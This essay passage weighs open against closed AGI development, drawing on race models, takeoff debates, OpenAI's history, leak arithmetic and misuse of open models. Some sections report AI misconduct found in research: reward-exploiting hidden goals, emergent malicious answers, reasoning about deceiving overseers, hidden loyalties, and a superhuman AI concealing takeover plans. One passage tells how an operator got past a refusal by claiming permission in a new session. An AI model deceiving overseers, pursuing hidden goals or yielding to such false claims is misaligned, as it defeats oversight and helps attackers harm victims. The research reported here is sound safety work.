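Advocates of a closed team could accept all this and reply that an AGI's flaw may come to light too late. Heartbleed had been on servers for two years when people found it, and administrators then installed a fix. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that testing could not guarantee that an AI had received the right values and that a single misstep could be fatal. If he was right, public review has to find the flaw before the AGI is launched.

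Linus's law relies on users running into bugs, but nobody can safely discover by using a superhuman AI that it has the wrong goal, so much of the law's mechanism is missing. Reviewers can still read the code and test weaker versions, though ordinary software suggests that finding flaws this way could take years. With a median lifetime of 2.6 years, about 77 per cent of the old flaws in OpenBSD would have survived the first year of scrutiny if each had the same chance of discovery every year.

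Hibbard could answer that the need to get everything right before launch is the best reason to have more reviewers. This is a good answer if the reviewers can work before the design is complete enough to run. An open project could publish its mathematics early and ask readers to look for errors. But people can check the final program only once they have it, and then they can also run it. Even if the project publishes a correction the next day, it cannot make the owner of a fork install the correction.

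### The charge of security through obscurity

Critics of secrecy sometimes called it "security through obscurity", a pejorative term in computer security for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers prefer to publish a cipher, invite everyone to attack it, and keep only the key secret. A cipher that survives years of attack deserves more trust than one only its inventors have studied.

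A LessWrong commenter who favoured responsible closed groups replied that the insult applies when a group invents its own secret method instead of using a public, well-tested one. The commenter said such groups should adopt a tested way to build a safe AGI if one existed, but there was none. The commenter thought the closest precedent was the great powers' effort during and after the Second World War to restrict dangerous scientific and technical knowledge. For decades, American companies needed the Commerce Department's permission to export advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union and its allies.

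The reply makes a good point about the purpose of secrecy. A bank that hides its cipher hopes nobody will notice the cipher's weaknesses, whereas an AGI team that hides its code wants to stop others from building the machine, and would want to even if the code were perfect. The reply is less convincing about quality. Cryptographers have come to trust ciphers only by publishing untested ones and letting others try to break them. If nobody has a tested method for safe AGI, that is also a reason to let more people test the candidates.

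### From reading code to examining weights

Participants in the debate of the 2000s mostly assumed that someone who read an AGI's code carefully could learn how it would behave. Today's strongest AI systems are trained neural networks, and their code reveals very little about their behavior. A few hundred lines of code are enough to run a simple language model, but its output depends on its weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A thousand people could therefore read the code without finding out whether the model lies.

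Researchers have to study a model partly as a biologist studies an animal, by watching what it does, recording its internal activity, and altering parts of it to see what changes. Anyone with the weights can do this, but the source code alone is not enough.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment" in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they trained the model further on examples of insecure computer code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance recommending that AIs enslave humans. GPT-4o's weights were secret, but outsiders could make the discovery because OpenAI sold a service that let customers train the model on their own examples.

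They could not use that service to look inside the model. In June 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the malicious answers. When they removed the pattern, most of the bad behaviour disappeared. Removing a pattern found in one badly trained copy also worked on copies trained on different data. OpenAI staff found something similar inside GPT-4o that month. Without open weights, the public would have had to rely on the company's account of what happens inside a model in such cases.

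Open weights also let researchers test a model without going through its owner's website. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests and about 27 per cent when the request mentioned a customer in Tibet. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause. It could not tell whether anybody had intended the effect, since DeepSeek had not released the training data. In 2026, researchers who tested how long safeguards survive further training also needed the weights, because they had to do the retraining themselves.

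In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment that tested how much access helps. Its researchers had secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and four teams tried to discover this hidden goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only question the model failed. This suggests that access helps, but four teams and one model are a small sample, and the training data may have helped more than the weights.

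The second experiment is less favourable to open weights. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that they do not disclose when asked. An AI investigator tried to find these behaviours. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model, which people can also do with a closed model. However, the AuditBench team built its models from an open-weight one, and would otherwise have needed a company's cooperation.

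Companies can let outsiders do more than query a closed model. In 2025 OpenAI let Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, read the reasoning of its o3 model, which ordinary customers could not see. Apollo found cases in which the model reasoned about deceiving its overseers. As in the supervised inspection that a LessWrong commenter proposed in 2010, the company chooses the inspectors. It can also alter or withdraw the model, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the test. Researchers who download open weights can repeat their tests for as long as they keep a copy, but the most capable models, whose faults may matter most, are usually closed.

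## Could one project pull ahead of all the others?

Both the time outsiders have to find a flaw in an AGI and the value of keeping its code private depend on how fast the AGI improves. A small closed team can protect the world only if it gets well ahead of everyone else and stays there. No small team is likely to do so if AGI improves over many years while ideas and staff move between companies, and a careless group's AI would then face others of about the same ability. Publishing code is most dangerous if the first launch cannot be corrected afterwards.

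### A toolmaker that keeps its tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff inside a single project, which he thought would take weeks or hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his description of it as a "fast, local increase in capability".

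Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help improve each other, as when better drills lead to better lathes, which lead to better drills. UberTool plans to spend millions on developing a set of tools like this. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

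The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

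Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor could use its output to make its next improvement. He argued that Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to make further improvements. Hanson did not see why this should give AIs a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

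Whether a closed project could pull ahead depends on where the thousands of small insights come from. If an AI can produce them, the project could run thousands of copies of it as an in-house community of toolmakers. But a closed project cuts itself off from these insights if they come mainly from customers, suppliers and rival engineers trying things out in the world. Engelbart's group is poor evidence on this question because its tools could not generate ideas for improvements.

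Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when resources are unequal or designs depend on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards or depend on one another's products. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily. Open source deliberately releases information and sets a shared standard, so by this reasoning it makes a runaway winner less likely. Hanson noted that anyone who cared mainly about the winner's quality would want more variation, which is roughly what the Singularity Institute hoped for.

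Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He thought competitors share more when they have similar values and do not see themselves as racing for a Holy Grail, so Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects are to cooperate. In December Hanson argued that AIs able to exchange what they had learned would beat isolated ones. If he was right, a secretive project would protect its own discoveries but lose the benefit of learning from others.

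### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of hasty rivals mathematically. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model assumes that the first launch is final, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

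A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary AGI company, has one rival called Alder. Let *e* be 1 and µ be 2, and give Larch a capability of 1.5 and Alder 1.2. Larch wins whatever the teams know, but its AI is not equally safe in each case:

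- **Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** Each believes that it has an even chance. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points, but would also add a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it won. This isn't worth it, so both choose full safety and the risk is zero.
- **Each knows only its own capability.** The best choice works out at a safety level of half the team's capability. Larch chooses 0.75, and the risk is 25 per cent.
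- **Both know both capabilities.** If Larch chose 0.5, Alder could win by going just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success instead of a certain loss. Larch has to cut its safety to 0.3, where Alder could only tie by taking no precautions at all. The risk is 70 per cent.

When both teams know everything, the winner's safety is the gap between them divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Knowledge therefore does the most harm when the teams are close, but it can help when the gap is wide. If Larch had a capability of 1.9 and Alder 0.4, Larch would know it could be fully safe and still win, whereas it would run a 5 per cent risk if it knew only its own capability. Close races are common enough here for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is zero when teams know nothing, 33 per cent when they know only their own capabilities,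 and 42 per cent when they know everyone's.

The pattern has an exception when µ and *e* are both 0.5. The average risk is then 78 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities, but 67 per cent if they know everybody's. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, if teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own.

### What sharing code would change

Armstrong and colleagues modelled openness about capability. A team could announce how good its AI was without releasing any code, or release code without revealing its progress. Sharing code would change other parts of the model. The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas using invented sizes for each change.

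| Situation | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Shared code removes nine-tenths of the difference in capability | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Shared code brings in three more teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Shared methods halve the cost of safety | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Sharing builds trust and halves enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |

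An open project might cause all of these changes at once, so the result depends on their sizes, which nobody has measured. If public code removed nine-tenths of the difference between two teams, safety would have to take a tenth of the resources it did before to return the risk to its earlier level. A project that publishes only its safety methods also reduces the resources needed for safety, but does much less of the harm.

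Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. Sharing the winnings is another way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model under which the winner gives away part of its profits. If Larch and Alder both pledged half to causes that each valued as highly as its own success, their enmity would in effect fall by half. Larch would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, without publishing any code. Bova and colleagues found that pledges made before anyone has a clear lead can in theory produce full safety and leave every firm better off. They acknowledged that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

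The original model also leaves out time, so teams choose once and cannot watch one another, respond or stop. A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms agree to slow down, but they can observe one another's private progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the more a firm can gain by breaking the agreement before anyone reacts. Knowing about rivals' progress therefore makes a slowdown easier to maintain, which is the opposite of its usual effect in a single race. A government that wanted companies to slow down together would have good reason to make them report their capabilities, but would not need to make them publish their code.

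### Bostrom's conclusions in 2017

Bostrom, one of the model's designers, thought in his later paper on openness that the most important effect of publishing code and research would be a closer race. If everybody has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front.

The size of a project's lead matters most near the end of development. A team with a working AI might need six more months to build and test its controls. If it has a year's lead, it can take that time. In a tight race, it has to choose between launching without controls and losing the lead to someone less careful. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom expected that, with enough competitors near the front, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

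He expected openness to help big organisations only in some cases. Suppose an AGI needs five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. A group of ten then has a 65 per cent chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret, the group is about 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five. If four ideas are already public, it is only six or seven times as likely to find the last. A small closed team therefore has its best chance when everyone else publishes. But if hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever has the most computers.

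Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and found this attractive. But openness would also make a single coordinated world authority less likely. He worried that some future weapon might be cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against, and that a world of many independent powers might not survive it. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, partly because developers who shared code might all copy the same flaw.

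His overall judgement was tentative and depended on whose interests count. For someone concerned with all future generations, he thought the political effects of openness seemed negative on balance. For someone who gives priority to people alive today, faster progress and a wider spread of its benefits matter more.

He recommended different policies for different kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but, as he cited the 2013 model to show, may make the race worse. He thought sharing code and research might pose little danger while advanced AI was still far off, because the information would have spread by the time it was built anyway.

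A developer could therefore start open and close later. Bostrom argued that if a developer can stop being open at the critical moment, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons to want openness. OpenAI had by then privately discussed starting open and closing later.

### OpenAI and Dr. Amoral

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that its work would be open source and available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this might help a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor.

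The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was the wrong person to worry about. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join her and give her a long lead. Like the LessWrong opponent of open code in 2010, Alexander thought publication would erase that lead and let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

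He compared this to a scenario in which scientists in the 1920s, fearing that one country will monopolise atomic bombs, invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys half the world. The comparison is a fair description of the danger if one careless launch would be fatal, but it isn't evidence that one would be.

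Alexander's argument for expecting a fatal launch relied on a hard takeoff. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. An AI as intelligent as a cow might therefore need little more than extra simulated neurons to surpass humans. Researchers would then learn little about how the superhuman AI would behave by testing the cow-level one. He granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow, but he thought its benefits would be modest even then, because governments could break up or regulate a company that became too powerful.

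Hibbard and Goertzel had just begun their own campaign. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the article they wrote with colleagues to launch their petition, argued that groups falling behind in a race may expose the public to risk, and that transparency would let the public know in time to act. Hibbard and Goertzel then answered the critics separately in March 2016.

Hibbard repeated that the first human-level AI would need huge computing resources and time to learn from the world. It would probably already use its computers fairly efficiently, he added, so its abilities could not suddenly multiply. Even adding neurons might not be simple, since larger mammal brains have both more neurons and more connections per neuron. Dr. Amoral might use the open code, Hibbard argued, but governments could detect and stop a project that large if the public demanded it.

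Hibbard did not think slow progress would produce many equal AIs, however. An intelligent AI could earn money and use it to buy more intelligence, so the first few would increase their advantage over latecomers. He therefore agreed that a few projects could pull ahead of the world, but he expected this to take long enough for politics to matter. His plan depends on governments being willing to act against a large secret project, including one of their own.

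In his reply, *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel distinguished two possibilities. If a fairly simple design makes anyone who knows it far more powerful than everybody else, there is a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. If AGI comes from combining many different parts over several years, secrecy is harder to defend, because big companies lose staff too often to keep such a system secret and a diverse community has a lot to contribute to it. Goertzel did not claim a "simple, knockout argument" for openness, but he denied that the other side had one.

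### What OpenAI's founders decided

Alexander's essay had meanwhile reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message. Within an hour Sutskever replied with the email in which he accepted the case for becoming less open, and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued. His lawsuit complained that the company had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In the main text of its reply, OpenAI quotes only Sutskever's conclusion, which does not mention the condition he started from, a hard takeoff. Willison also quotes the sentence stating that condition.

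The founders had never privately intended to release everything, though Altman's interview with Levy would have led readers to expect much more openness. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have to keep discussing what to open-source, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 the co-founder Greg Brockman suggested telling *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

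### How much computing power it takes

OpenAI says its staff realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. This hurt the prospects of any small team without rich backers. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises Yudkowsky's belief that a group like MIRI could beat Google or the Pentagon, and quotes his remark in 2011 that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing". The remark was reasonable about the past, but the strongest AI systems since then have come from companies with enormous numbers of chips, and nobody has built a comparable one on the modest cluster he had in mind in 2001.

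Hibbard was right that building these systems takes resources few institutions have, but running a finished one takes far fewer. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, on about 16,000 specialised chips. A single server with eight such chips can run a compressed copy, so publishing the weights made the model available to anyone with such a server. A government could probably notice a training project the size of Meta's, but it has little chance of noticing every copy of the finished model.

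Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, is the closest thing today to the institute's old plan. It set out to build a safe superhuman AI with a small team, without releasing any other product first. Its team resembles the one Yudkowsky wanted, but its budget is much larger. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025.

### How far behind the open models are

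The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months that December. The estimates differ because there is no single scale of ability, and a model can match another on mathematics tests but do worse on long tasks.

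DeepSeek shows how quickly a lead can shrink. OpenAI released a preview of its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and described how it had trained the model. Knowing that the approach worked probably gave DeepSeek a large part of what it needed. Hanson expected leaks of this kind to keep competitors close.

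These comparisons may understate the gap, since they cover only released models. A company that holds back its best system for six months has a longer lead than its public products show, and this delay worried the designers of the 2026 model. Open developers can also catch up partly by training on closed models' answers, which helps them follow a leader but not overtake one.

A lead of a few months would barely cover the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. Keeping code private might not provide even that much, because the leading closed companies are also close to one another. A closed company that paused would have to worry about its closed rivals before the open ones. The field is also broad, with 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries according to a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The paper also argues that racing itself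 promotes secrecy, so some of today's secrecy may result from close competition and do little to reduce it.

### Whether self-improvement would sustain itself

All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI, but Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens when the AI does that work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported an early example of AI improving itself. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, had found a way to shorten Gemini's training by 1 per cent. That gain is far too small to set off a takeoff by itself.

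Whether such gains build on one another depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. Researchers express this as a number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AIs do all the research and have enough chips for their experiments, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when it is below 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gave a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so their evidence did not settle whether *r* is above or below 1.

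If the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 19 months when *r* is 1.2 and about six years when *r* is 0.8. Both are longer than the weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described. A much higher *r* or a faster first doubling would shorten these times, while a shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen them.

On the same figures, a modest lead could grow. With *r* at 1.2, a company two months ahead of a rival on the same path starts with software about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. By the time it reaches the thousandfold improvement, its software is about 3.5 times as efficient, although it is still only two months ahead. If it publishes each improvement, the rival can copy it and the difference largely disappears. Secrecy would therefore be more useful to a leader during such a period than it is now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that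 developers in a hurry have less time to study systems at each level of ability before the next arrives. A leader with a two-month advantage would face this problem too, unless it was willing to use those two months for study.

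## Is the greater danger outsiders with the code or insiders with the secret?

A long lead gives a closed team time for safety work, but it also gives the team power over everyone else. The Singularity Institute's supporters mainly feared what outsiders would do with a copy of the code, while Hibbard, who regarded an AGI's designers as agents of all humanity, mainly feared the designers and their backers.

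### The chance that somebody launches

Suppose an AGI is unsafe and *n* groups hold copies of it. If each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe and launching it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent, that chance is about 23 per cent for five groups, 64 per cent for twenty and 99 per cent for a hundred.

None of these groups has to be malicious to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled people who all want what is best for everyone but can each act without the others' consent. Each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the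 errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half.

Publication can be an action of this kind. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. One group that disagreed with the four governments was enough to end the secret, though Bostrom and his co-authors do not claim that publishing the mechanism was a mistake.

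The formula assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they share code. They would probably also use the same tests and read the same papers. If they shared every mistake, twenty groups would be no more likely to launch than one. If instead a common misconception fooled every group 4 per cent of the time, and private mistakes made up the rest of each group's 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the twenty would launch would be about 22 per cent.

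The formula also assumes that all the groups are equally careful. If nineteen groups each have a 1 per cent chance of error and one has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of at least one error is about 59 per cent, mostly because of the careless group. Unlike a closed team, which can try not to hire careless people, an open-source project can't choose who downloads its code.

Openness might make each group less likely to err, because a critic who finds a flaw can warn them all. But twenty independent groups would each need an error chance of about 0.26 per cent to be no more dangerous together than one closed team with a 5 per cent chance. Public criticism would therefore have to cut the chance of error almost twentyfold in every group, including any that ignored the critics.

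The paper's remedies are to share information, to be more reluctant to act when many others could, or to defer to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Coordinating like this would be harder for people with copies of a public program, because they may not know who else has one.

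Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to defer to peers. If people had always done so, many dissidents would have kept quiet, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought existing institutions often limit the damage. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm by passing it on, because later trials are meant to find its side effects. He thought the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged to all three. The arithmetic is therefore more worrying for an AGI that nobody could stop after launch than for a model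 whose harm other people can notice and repair.

### Do people misuse what they can download?

Goertzel and Pitt suggested, without giving figures, that terrorists lack the skills to use dangerous public knowledge. The record of biological attacks mostly supports them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, apparently because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. But two years later the sect killed more than a dozen people with sarin, a nerve gas.

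The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are a warning about insiders. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against anthrax. Ivins killed himself before he could stand trial, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a skilled scientist whom the government had trusted with anthrax.

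Scott Alexander, who had argued against OpenAI's original openness, used the same record in 2026 to argue against an early ban on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first effect might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and he thinks the government would then panic and ban open models.

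Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last. He thinks safety advocates should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning. A superhuman AI planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a first small disaster would be foolish. Criminal hacking, by contrast, will cause many small disasters, and he expects governments to respond to them.

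The median is a poor guide to the worst case. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills 100,000 people, the median death toll is zero but the average is 1,000. Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on the number of attempts. Suppose AI's contribution doubles every four months, so that going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes three years. With six attempts a year, about 18 attempts in that time could alarm the government. With an average of one every ten years, there is a 74 per cent chance that there would be no attempts in that time. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more common, and that hacking would get people's attention anyway.

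A ban would also come too late for models people had already downloaded. It would work only if the really dangerous abilities were still to come, and if developers in China and elsewhere stopped publishing too.

He worries less than he did when OpenAI began, because AI has turned out to depend more on computing power and training than he and other critics foresaw. They had assumed that it would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. People with open weights can use a model but, he says, cannot improve on it. They can retrain it to behave worse, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the essay, but most of them could not make it more capable. If he is right, most people with copies of today's models should not count towards *n* in the launch formula.

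The best-documented misuse of open models involves images. Since 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has reported that offenders run open image models on their own computers to make sexual images of children. No company sees the offenders' requests, so none can refuse them. This misuse requires little skill, which fits Goertzel and Pitt's explanation.

The evidence from hacking is less clear. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malicious software that got its commands from an open-weight model made by Alibaba. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The commands collected information about a computer and copied its documents, which a competent hacker could have done without AI. The software reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the attackers did not run the model privately,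 even though its open weights allowed them to.

IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a criminal who left a server open to the internet, where researchers found his notes and tools. He had used OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out programming tasks, though the model he used with it was not necessarily open. Most of what he tried failed, and his successes came from leaked passwords and one flaw that victims had not fixed.

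Other reports also fail to separate open models from closed ones. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) estimates that a campaign in which people approved the AI's steps targeted 62 organisations. The percentage in the headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) does not alone show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

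Criminals use closed models too. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), a suspected ransomware operator used Anthropic's Claude while breaking into six organisations in June 2026. In one case, Claude refused to continue because nobody had confirmed that the victim had agreed to a test, but the operator started a new session, claimed to have permission, and got the help.

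Access controls still cause criminals some trouble. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it instructions for a largely automatic hacking campaign. Using other people's models saved them money, kept them anonymous, and avoided provider bans on their own accounts. Symantec's researchers thought the attackers' tool reduced the skill needed for a broad campaign. Someone who runs open weights at home doesn't need a provider account that could be banned, but does have to pay for the computer.

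These cases show that criminals adopt AI quickly and can easily get around a closed model's refusals, but not that open weights have yet caused a catastrophe or made hackers much more successful than closed models would have. This is reassuring about the models available so far, but it is little evidence about a model that could guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon.

### How secrets get out

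The launch formula also applies to leaks. If each of twenty people on a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is again about 64 per cent. At 1 per cent each, a staff of 100 still has about a 63 per cent chance of a leak.

Goertzel and Pitt listed a member's defection among three ways a closed group can fail. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of that risk because its security was strict and most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making. At least two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, still gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a committed communist, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945, several weeks before its first test. Theodore Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. The first Soviet bomb,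 tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

Hall later said he had feared what would happen if the United States alone had the bomb. He acted unilaterally, with much the same motive as some advocates of open AGI. A closed team that chose its members for their concern about humanity might be more likely to include someone like him, since people with that concern might decide that humanity would be safer if nobody had a monopoly.

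Secrecy did delay the Soviet atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came four years after the American one, and historians often estimate that the spies saved only a year or two. But Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after they got the design, while someone who steals a trained AI needs only computers to run it. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted a copy online about a week later. Those weights were harder to keep secret than weights held by a small team, because Meta had shared them with many people.

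Supporters of closed development recommended a small team because it is less likely to leak, but a small team is also less likely to expose its own wrongdoing. Suppose the leaders plan to use an AGI to take power, and each member who knows has a 20 per cent chance of warning the public. If fifty members know, a warning is almost certain, but if only five know, there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody speaks.

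### Who controls a secret project

In the other two failures on Goertzel and Pitt's list, someone subverts the leaders or an outside power takes the work by force. The government did not need force in the Manhattan Project because it was in charge from the start. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. Truman did not see the petition before he used the bomb. Many of the scientists had helped build it with good intentions, fearing that Germany would get one first, but they had little say in its use.

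OpenAI is a more recent example of control shifting. Its non-profit board, which was supposed to put humanity ahead of investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board was replaced. People disagree about whether the old board was right, but its formal authority was not enough to control the company once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

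In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted open-source code partly so that the engineers could leave a meddling board and take a fork of the code with them. OpenAI's engineers had the same power without open code, because a rich company was ready to hire them. The public had no such power and learned little at the time about why the board had acted.

The danger from insiders also grows as the AI becomes more obedient. In an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell imagined an AGI that works like Google Maps (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A person names a goal, and the machine recommends the best way to reach it but takes no action itself. Karnofsky worried more that somebody would use it to take over the world than that it would act on goals of its own. He thought the first reckless person to turn one on would probably win, even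 if the machine never rewrote its own code.

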